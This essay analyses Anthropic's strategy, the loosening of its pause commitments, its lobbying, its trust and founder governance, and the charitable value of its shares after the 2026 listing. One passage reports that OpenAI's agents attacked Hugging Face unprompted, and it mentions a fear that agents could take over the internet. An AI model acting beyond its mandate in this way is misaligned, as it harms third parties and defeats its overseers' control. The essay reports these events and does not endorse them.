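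Others worried about a "hardware overhang". If developers held back while chips kept improving, somebody could later use all that computing power at once, and AI would improve suddenly with little warning. The critic replies that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later became an Anthropic trustee, thinks the overhang was real and guesses that it mattered more than all the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed.

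The critic estimates that OpenAI brought products like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but nobody can test that. This history is better evidence about the judgement of Anthropic's founders than about the company's effects, since they would probably have kept building larger models at OpenAI if they had stayed.

Opponents also think Anthropic makes the race look respectable. If people who fear extinction are building frontier AI, an engineer or a senator might reasonably conclude that there is a safe way to do it. One objection to the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" was that it implied this.

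The company also employs people who might otherwise restrain it. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic acquires shares, friends and confidential information, all of which make it harder to campaign against the company later. The same forum critic sees a pattern: safety-minded funders backed DeepMind, then OpenAI because people distrusted DeepMind's owner, then Anthropic because people distrusted OpenAI. All three came to depend on technology giants for money and computing power. Supporters can reply that the distrust was justified each time, but people who had seen this happen twice had good reason not to rely on Anthropic's good intentions alone.

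Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wants governments to halt frontier AI development. She thinks effective altruists should build public support for a halt instead of trying to influence the companies from inside. Her strategy depends on a halt being politically possible. If it isn't, a campaign like hers might still make milder rules easier to pass, but it would not give anyone access to the companies' models.

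### What early investors understood

Several early backers believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of what AI can do. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first round, got that impression from talking to Amodei. So did Nishad Singh of FTX, according to another forum post, which relies partly on unnamed sources. The writer Gwern Branwen, who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build very strong models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to go first.

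Anthropic's early behaviour fits this account. In March 2023 it said that it had trained Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. It released the model once the gap with other public systems had narrowed. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a presentation in which Anthropic told investors it planned a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic could have built that model and still kept its strongest models private. But its release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 was inconsistent with that approach, because the company said the model outperformed its peers on most common tests.

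Some Anthropic employees later answered that the company had never explicitly committed to holding back, though doing so might have been its strategy for a couple of years. No written promise has come to light, and Moskovitz and the others may have mistaken Amodei's description of current plans for a promise. He may also have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, or told people what they wanted to hear.

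All three are unlikely to have invented the same detailed policy, so Amodei probably said something close to it. At best, he left a major investor with a false impression about something very important, and the company then changed course without telling the people who had relied on it. One AI safety researcher thinks Anthropic was probably right to push the frontier, but still believes its leaders were either dishonest about whether they would do so or careless in predicting their own behaviour.

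### Lobbying on AI bills

Critics say Anthropic has publicly asked for regulation while weakening actual bills. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic did not support the original version. It opposed letting the state sue a company before harm had occurred or was imminent, and opposed creating a new state agency with power to set and enforce safety requirements.

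Anthropic answered that AI safety was too young a science for fixed rules. The company had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product launch, and it thought an agency without experience of frontier models might do harm. It preferred making companies liable for any catastrophe they caused. Opponents found this position strange for a company that warns of human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

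By one critic's count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Amodei then sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter describing the bill's benefits, but the company never formally endorsed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. The public letters show that Anthropic wanted a weaker law. The accusation that it also tried to defeat the bill is based mostly on anonymous sources, though it did propose amendments that would have sent the bill back through more committees. Many of the bill's supporters welcomed Amodei's letter, and other AI companies did more to oppose the bill.

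Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a clearer example of a bad argument in 2025, when he warned that the fines in New York's RAISE Act were a "real risk to smaller companies". The bill then covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which excluded nearly every small company. By 2026 Amodei was citing the act as a law that protects smaller companies, because it now applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. This revision may explain some of the change in tone, but it doesn't explain Clark's original claim. Lawfare notes that start-ups still dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance.

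Amodei's demands have become much stronger since then. In 2025 he wrote that state laws should concentrate on transparency. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he advised people to "intervene as surgically as possible". Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared legislatures to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a full day to say hello to another tree, and argued that governments should have the power to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems.

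By November, Amodei wanted authorities to be able to block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, publicly report serious incidents, and accept audits by the government or a body it had approved. He now opposes the idea that complying with such a law should protect a company from lawsuits.

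In late 2026, Amodei agrees on most of these points with the people who criticised Anthropic over SB 1047. He could point out that the models have become far more dangerous since 2024, but the critics always argued that legislators should act before the danger arrived, because passing a law takes years.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was its best answer in 2023 to people who feared an AI race. The company promised not to train or release more capable models until it had safeguards to match, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In March 2024 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, described the strategy as writing commitments that would keep Anthropic from contributing to catastrophe, and then working only within them.

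Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. It dropped its promise to plan for a pause from later versions, and one critic could find no announcement of the change. In October 2024, it also removed a promise to define the next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current level. It acknowledged this removal only in a later list of revisions, and told a reporter that the 2023 version was "outdated". In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed its requirement to protect models from theft by its own employees.

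The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic committed instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

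This argument is serious, and it follows from the reasoning supporters use to defend Anthropic. But it was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic promised to stop and gained goodwill for it. Effective altruists who supported the company because of that promise lost their reason to do so when the company withdrew it. Supporters can fairly reply that a promise the company expected to break would have been useless, and that withdrawing it openly was more honest.

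Anthropic is left with a statement of intent from Amodei, who writes that if the company ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Zvi points out that he doesn't explain how the company would find out. Critics have made a similar complaint since 2023, when Anthropic said it should assume that alignment might prove extremely hard until it had good evidence to the contrary, and that it would sound the alarm if it did. They ask which experimental result would count as that evidence.

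### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned in September 2026 after four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which in theory gave him an interest in harming a competitor, but he was warning about the whole industry. His post had more than 115 million views within days.

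According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called Anthropic's safety work inadequate to the pressure companies are under, but did not accuse the company of faking it. He said researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify carrying on.

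Hubinger, who by then led the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to NDTV, he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about much stronger systems that might emerge as AI improved itself.

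Both sides can use these statements. Supporters can say that a senior employee felt free to contradict any reassuring message from his employer, ten weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had until then largely avoided the public resignations that had troubled OpenAI. Opponents can ask how people who put the chance of human extinction at more than one in ten can keep building the technology.

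Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he worked there briefly and reported no misconduct, but it is stronger evidence about the supporters' first premise. If researchers at every frontier company continue because they expect the others to, each company gives the others a reason to continue. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

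### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He repeated most of Coxon's diagnosis without mentioning him, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Amodei said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

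His plan had three steps. Frontier companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not conclusions it merely disliked.

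This was a substantial concession to outside scrutiny, but evaluators can monitor a company without slowing it down. Infobae observed that a slowdown still depended on other people. Companies would need an exemption from American antitrust law before they could discuss a common pace. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the essay, though Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

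Opponents who called for a pause in 2023 could feel vindicated, but Amodei still thinks they were wrong then. He questions what researchers would have done with the extra time, given how little they could learn from the models of that period. He believes that even one or two more years now could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning holds for laboratory research, but he overlooks what governments could have done with three years to draft laws and negotiate with China, both of which he now considers urgent.

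At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others would follow. According to The Straits Times, the company said the delay had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public for a time.

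Anthropic will also experiment with a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen this wait, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can check little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new products in September and again ten days before its listing. The post nevertheless argues that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates in future, but Zvi reports that companies are not giving them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

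Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from release between February and June 2026, and that doing so probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. This is fairly good evidence that the company sometimes chooses caution over keeping its lead, but opponents can't tell from it whether Anthropic would choose caution if it were behind.

In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for the option of slowing down, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. This makes it harder to argue that everyone who joins such a company stops trying to restrain it. It also suggests that many of the signers don't think their employers can slow down alone.

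### Whether "trust" is the right question

Some of the charges against Anthropic are about honesty more than strategy. One of the best documented concerns agreements that it asked some departing employees to sign until 2024, which forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. After an outsider made this public, the co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company would not enforce the terms. He also said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but a researcher who had signed one replied that his had been entirely explicit.

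The critic who collected most of these complaints concluded that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. Several people who accepted much of the evidence disagreed with that framing. The safety researcher who favours pushing the frontier said it was a mistake to talk about trusting Anthropic at all, because executives, directors, investors and thousands of employees each control different things. He thought the useful question was whether it would be good to make the company more powerful, for example by taking a job that improves its models.

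He thinks many employees take their leaders' statements too literally. But he worries more that the leaders are less afraid of misaligned AI than he is and might go ahead when the evidence is ambiguous, a problem that would remain even if they were perfectly honest.

Another participant thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were secretly pursuing profit while deceiving their staff, since so many of them had left OpenAI in protest over such behaviour. Ordinary failures seemed much more likely, such as well-meaning leaders holding convenient beliefs, describing events in flattering ways or overlooking something in a large organisation. The participant therefore thought employees should ask which parts of the company do careful work, and whether its faults outweigh the good that their own work does.

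80,000 Hours similarly advises people choosing a career to judge each job at an AI company separately. It considers roles in safety or security often promising, but urges much more caution about roles that mainly make models more capable, which the experts it has consulted disagree about. This advice is sensible for an applicant, who can choose a team, but it doesn't completely settle whether to join the company, because good safety researchers also make the company more attractive to customers and recruits.

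Legislators and investors can't choose a team within Anthropic, so they have to decide how much to rely on what the company as a whole says it will do. It makes sense for them to ask whether it keeps its word. Someone on the forum compared Anthropic to a democracy, which may break its treaties even if most of its citizens are honest. Anthropic's record suggests that outsiders should treat its voluntary commitments as descriptions of current policy, which the company may change when they become burdensome.

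### The facts on which the dispute turns

Supporters and opponents could agree about every event in Anthropic's history and still disagree about whether the company should exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its research and example reduce that to 18%. Suppose also that competition from Anthropic makes dangerous systems arrive a year sooner. If the lost year of preparation adds one percentage point, the risk is 19% and Anthropic has helped. If it adds three, the risk is 21% and the world would be safer without the company.

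Nobody has measured how much risk Anthropic adds or removes, and critics complain that the company has never published its own estimate. Such an estimate would be very uncertain, but it would show which assumptions the company relies on. Researchers could at least study how quickly rivals respond to Anthropic's releases, and whether the safety measures those rivals copy are the expensive ones.

The difficulty of alignment matters even more. If careful engineering can make advanced AI safe, as Amodei believes, then having careful engineers at the frontier is very valuable. Zvi thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", in which case meeting them doesn't justify racing. Amodei said in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. A year later, Hubinger said that the company has no plan for superintelligence. That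 fits Zvi's view better, though the lack of a plan so far doesn't show that one is impossible.

They also disagree about whether a halt could work. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Zvi thinks the American lead over China is large enough to weaken this objection. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country took part. If Amodei said yes, he and Elmore would disagree mainly about politics, and evidence from negotiations with China could bring them closer. If he said no, they would disagree about how much danger to accept in order to cure diseases and speed up growth, and new facts about Anthropic probably wouldn't settle that.

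## Whether the movement has any control over the company

Effective altruists who objected when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause could do little except complain. Formal power over the company belongs to its directors, the trustees who elect most of them, and the seven founders. Effective altruists would control Anthropic only if they controlled at least one of these groups. The trustees are the most likely group, because for about a year each of them had a career in effective altruist organisations or in a charity that the movement's funders support.

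### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't determine who its directors are, so shareholders who wanted higher profits could elect people who cared about nothing else. To address this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares, Class T. These shares let the trustees elect a growing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The number rose as the company passed certain dates and funding totals, and is now four of seven, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The trust's stock, now a single share, carries no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

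The trustees can influence decisions about Claude only through other people. They elect directors, who supervise the executives, who decide how to train the model and whom to sell it to. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. But because they can replace most of the board, they could eventually have him dismissed by removing the directors they had elected and choosing others who were willing to do it, though this would be slow and very public.

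The trustees can fill four of the board's seven seats, a majority, but the software executive Jay Kreps resigned from one of the four in May 2026. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong. The three remaining directors chosen by the trustees were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, and a director elected by investors. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, so with the support of Daniela Amodei and the investors' director, he could have won most board votes that autumn even if all the trustees' choices had opposed him.

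The trustees also receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Presumably this gives their directors time to object.

### How people become trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's managers, its investors and effective altruist organisations do not appoint them, though trustees who came from such organisations could choose people they knew.

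The trustees own no shares in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this is meant to make them independent enough to balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. If they elected directors who delayed a profitable model, they would lose no money from the fall in the share price. They are, however, paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, as Weinberg and Pau reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (2026). A trustee who wanted to keep that income might avoid a fight with the company, although the other trustees decide whether to renew a term.

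In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which raises a more awkward question about trustees' independence. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee. But if trustees can move straight into senior posts at the company, a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to go along with the company. A waiting period of a year or two would remove most of that worry.

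Outsiders can read only some of the rules. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which defines the Class T share, is public, and the company has published its own summary of the trust. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October, and the voting agreement might require the trustees to choose directors in particular ways. This was a guess, since loops hadn't seen the voting agreement, but Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing it.

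According to published details of the trust agreement, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. This worried a forum critic, but someone the critic consulted said that it was normal in Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. It is still relevant to who has power over the trustees, because the published accounts mention no similar right for donors, charities or anyone else in the effective altruism movement.

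### Nine trustees and their ties

Nine people have served as trustees since 2023. The table lists them from the strongest tie to effective altruism to the weakest.

| Trustee | Period | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Robinson | 2023 until 2026 at the latest | Ran the Centre for Effective Altruism while he was a trustee |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Former managing director of GiveWell |
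| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Advised Open Philanthropy on AI |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 until 2026 at the latest | Heads Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell has long supported |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Founded a research centre at Georgetown University with Open Philanthropy's money |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | None known |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Until August 2026 | None known |
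| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | None known |

"None known" refers to a person's own career. Open Philanthropy has given grants to several large Washington think tanks, but these think tanks have many funders, so a grant is weak evidence about the people who run them.

All five original trustees had some tie to the movement. The case that effective altruists controlled Anthropic was strongest after Matheny and Christiano left, when Robinson, Shah and Bahl were the only trustees until 2025. All three came from the movement's organisations or charities it funds, and the trustees would later elect most of Anthropic's board.

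The three trustees didn't use the position to fill the board with effective altruists. They elected Kreps, who ran a data software company, and then Hastings. The board was closer to the movement before they appointed anyone, because Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, was a director until 2024. They could have looked for another director like him if they had wanted to give the movement a say.

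The trust has since moved away from effective altruism. According to announcements up to late October 2026, it will end the year with four members: Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and has a role in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund; Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, attributes the empty fifth seat to Cuéllar's departure. Only Shah has a known career tie to the movement, and he can't win a vote alone.

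None of the four trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have. Zvi thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current membership should reassure people who fear that effective altruists plan to use the trust to slow AI down, but people who hoped the trustees would restrain the company on technical grounds have more reason to be disappointed.

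### The founders' votes

The founders received a special share, called Class F, just before the listing. It carries 50.1% of the votes, including in the election of the three directors the trustees don't choose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders hold the share through a company they own together, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

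The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. Dario Amodei has about 2% of the company, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still control the vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the 50.1% is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. It disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

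The founders are now better evidence than the trustees for the claim that effective altruists control Anthropic. Four of the seven founders are enough to direct the share, and four have a personal tie to effective altruism on record. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark have signed the 10% Pledge, and Daniela Amodei wrote in 2017 that she was excited about effective altruism.

But this counts a promise from 2010 and a wedding website as membership today, and both Amodeis deny being members. It also assumes that the four would vote together for reasons the other three don't share. Most importantly, the votes belong to the founders themselves, and nobody in the movement could take them away even if all four broke with it.

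Gifts of shares don't seem likely to give the movement control either. Anthropic put about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund as Class N stock, which has no vote on ordinary matters. Dario Amodei also votes the shares that two charities hold, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### How the founders could dissolve the trust

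NPR reports that the founders can abolish the trust if all seven agree and they win a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. The trustees have no power to abolish the founders' share. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, imagined a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for more safety tests. He said the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

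He also pointed out that a cautious decision could lower the share price, and investors would then put pressure on the company. The founders each own shares worth more than $20 billion and the trustees own none, so the people who could remove the check are among those who could lose the most if it were used. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they would personally lose, but each still has billions at stake.

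Employees also have their own class of shares, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters, apparently including this one. According to Zvi, an employee's votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If effective altruists at Anthropic pledge more than their colleagues, they will have more votes per person. This is the only formal power in the structure likely to favour people with the movement's habits, and it is weak, because employees can't dissolve the trust unless every founder wants to.

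That requirement of unanimity is the best defence of the arrangement. One founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust, and the seven have disagreed in the past about other things without leaving. There is also a reasonable case for having some way out, since trustees who elect their own successors could become incompetent or come under somebody else's influence, and a trust that nobody could dissolve would then be stuck with them. Anthropic gives a similar reason in the prospectus, writing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It declined to comment further to the news agency for Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*

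On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei responded to the broader worry about commercial pressure by saying that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and that "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". His promise about how he would behave did not change the rules for dissolving the trust, so it would hardly satisfy the forum critic who called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changed.

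Power may eventually shift toward the trustees. The Class T share has no expiry date, while the Class F share will disappear as founders leave. Zvi concludes that the trustees will then run Anthropic, in the sense that no other shareholder will have comparable power. The choice of trustees could matter more in 2040 than it does now, and the present trustees will have started the chain of appointments that leads to the trustees of that time.

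### Influence without orders

There is no publicly known case of the trustees overruling Anthropic's management. The closest thing to a test was the delay in releasing the Mythos model in 2026. Stavros Gadinis, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley's law school, told NPR that the trust and the founders "were aligned" on holding it back, at a time when they felt they were ahead of their competitors. Because they agreed, the delay doesn't show whose view would prevail in a dispute.

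The trustees may have had more effect in private. They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg and Pau, and executives have a reason to listen because they know the trustees can replace most of the board. The company might drop a bad plan because a trustee disapproved, and outsiders would never find out. But the trustees have been slow to fill seats, both on the board and in the trust itself, which doesn't suggest that they are eager to use their power.

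Advice of this kind is influence rather than control, because the people who receive it can ignore it. In early 2025 Robinson was both a trustee of Anthropic and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he could not have imposed the centre's wishes on the company alone. If the centre had wanted Anthropic to stop training larger models, he would have had to persuade at least one of the other two trustees, and together they would have needed the support of enough directors to outvote the rest of the board. The trustees' job was to hold Anthropic to its own stated purpose, and they had no duty to do what the centre wanted. Even if he had succeeded, Anthropic would have been following the centre's policy and not the movement's, since the centre doesn't direct the movement.

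People from the movement can also use their influence in ways that go against what many others in it want. Holden Karnofsky has probably done more than any trustee to bring effective altruist thinking into Anthropic's decisions, yet he led the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the promise to pause.

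## Anthropic's wealth and the independence of effective altruist organisations

Some effective altruist organisations may come to depend on Anthropic's money, though effective altruists can't give the company orders. People close to the movement paid for most of Anthropic's early research. The company's founders and staff may soon give the movement far more, because they have promised a large part of their shares to charity. At early December's share price, those promises and the company's own fund for public purposes are together worth more than $300 billion. Most of that money hasn't been transferred yet, and none of the arrangements reserves any of it specifically for effective altruism.

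### What the listing was worth

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. CNBC later gave $93.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. Both figures are probably right, because the second is 15% higher and banks that run a listing can usually sell up to 15% more shares if demand is strong. The money belongs to the company, except for anything the founders received for their own shares, and none of it is a donation. The listing matters to charities because Anthropic's staff now own shares with a public price and millions of possible buyers.

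Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, then closed at $121.04 on 3 December. A promise of one million shares was worth about $74 million at the low point and about $121 million eight days later.

Published valuations of the whole company are a poor guide to these changes. The listing price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and CNA gave roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, although the share price had risen by almost half. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13.3 billion, presumably because the first includes shares promised but not yet issued. The number of shares is a better starting point for estimating what the charitable promises are worth.

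### A fund that the company owns

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846,840,960 shares, just under 5% of the company on the larger count, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*, although its name suggests a charity. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year and publish their tax returns, but ordinary companies don't have to do either.

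Anthropic therefore decides what the fund pays for and when. Two people with ties to effective altruism are close to these decisions. Neil Buddy Shah, formerly of GiveWell, has a role in the fund, and Jack Clark, who signed the 10% Pledge, is Anthropic's head of public benefit, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. Either could argue for causes the movement favours, but they would be spending the company's money for the company's stated purposes.

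Those purposes are broad. Anthropic has mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports. Its main example is the effect of AI on jobs. The first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, about a quarter of 1% of the value of the fund's shares at $95 each. Anthropic says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving, but that promise doesn't obviously cover grants to research groups whose reports influence legislators.

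The fund may grow, because Anthropic's board can add up to two percentage points of the company's shares each time the share price rises by 50%. The first such threshold is $124.50. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* reports that the price touched $125 in overnight trading in early December. Overnight trading may well not count, and the board can decline to add anything. But if it added the full two points at $124.50, the fund would receive about 360 million more shares, worth roughly $45 billion, which is larger than almost any donation in history.

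### How the employee match works

Anthropic employees can pledge some of their shares to causes they choose, and the company adds more. It adds three shares for each one from longer-serving employees and one for each from newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. If an early employee gives 10,000 shares at $121.04 each, worth $1.2 million, charities receive $4.8 million in total. If a newer employee gives the same number, they receive $2.4 million.

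Anthropic pays its part in Class N stock, which carries almost no voting rights. A charity loses little by this, because the shares generally convert to ordinary shares when it sells them to a buyer unconnected with the company, according to International Business Times.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or around 2,650 people, take part in the scheme. Even if all 50 to 60 known signatories of the 10% Pledge are among them, they make up only about 2% of participants. Most participants therefore have no public tie to Giving What We Can, and joining the scheme is no better a sign of effective altruism than giving to charity through any other employer.

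The amount of matched money depends on how many shares people give, though, not on how many people give them, and the three-to-one rate lets the company's earlier staff direct much more of it. The earliest of them also joined when effective altruists made up a larger part of the company, so the movement's share of the matched money could easily be several times its share of the participants.

### The founders' promise of 80%

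All seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth. Mint describes the promises as non-binding, and Dagens PS says the founders can revoke them.

KSL's figure of $112 billion for the founders' promise is consistent with what is known of their shareholdings. The six largest disclosed holdings range from 240.6 million shares for Dario Amodei to about 244 million for Tom Brown, and total 1.45 billion. The seventh founder, Sam McCandlish, owns no more than Amodei. If he owns about 240 million, the seven have 1.69 billion shares and have promised 1.35 billion of them, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

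Early in 2026, Transformer valued the same promise at $37.8 billion, based on what private investors were then paying for shares. Its value has since tripled, though no founder has promised more. A founder who keeps the promise in full would still have about 48 million shares, worth almost $6 billion in early December. That makes the promise easier to keep than most people would guess, and the founders would also keep control of the company. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

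The founders have already turned a small part of their holdings into cash. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing, or 1.4% of a typical founder's stake. At $83 a share, that would bring each founder about $280 million, and they can spend the money or give it away as they like.

### Where the $156 billion comes from

TechCrunch estimated that the listing could direct up to $156 billion to charity. It added together the Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and the company's match, valuing each share at about $95.

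The fund's 847 million shares are worth $80 billion at $95 each. Anthropic disclosed that it had reserved more than 550 million shares for the match, to meet promises staff made before 30 September. At the same price, these are worth $52 billion, or $53 billion if the reserve is slightly larger, as TechCrunch's figure implies.

The number of shares staff have promised has to be inferred from the 550 million reserved to match them. If 84% of the reserved shares, or 462 million, are for people who get a three-to-one match, those people must have promised 154 million. The other 88 million reserved shares match an equal number from newer staff. The total promised is then 242 million shares, worth $23 billion, which is TechCrunch's figure. It would be 183 million shares, or $17 billion, if every match were three to one, and 550 million, or $52 billion, if every match were one to one.

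| | Shares | At $73.85 (low of 25 November) | At $95 (TechCrunch) | At $121.04 (close on 3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $62.5 billion | $80.4 billion | $102.5 billion |
| Company's match | 550 million | $40.6 billion | $52.3 billion | $66.6 billion |
| Staff's own promises | 242 million | $17.9 billion | $23.0 billion | $29.3 billion |
| **TechCrunch's total** | 1,639 million | $121.0 billion | $155.7 billion | $198.4 billion |
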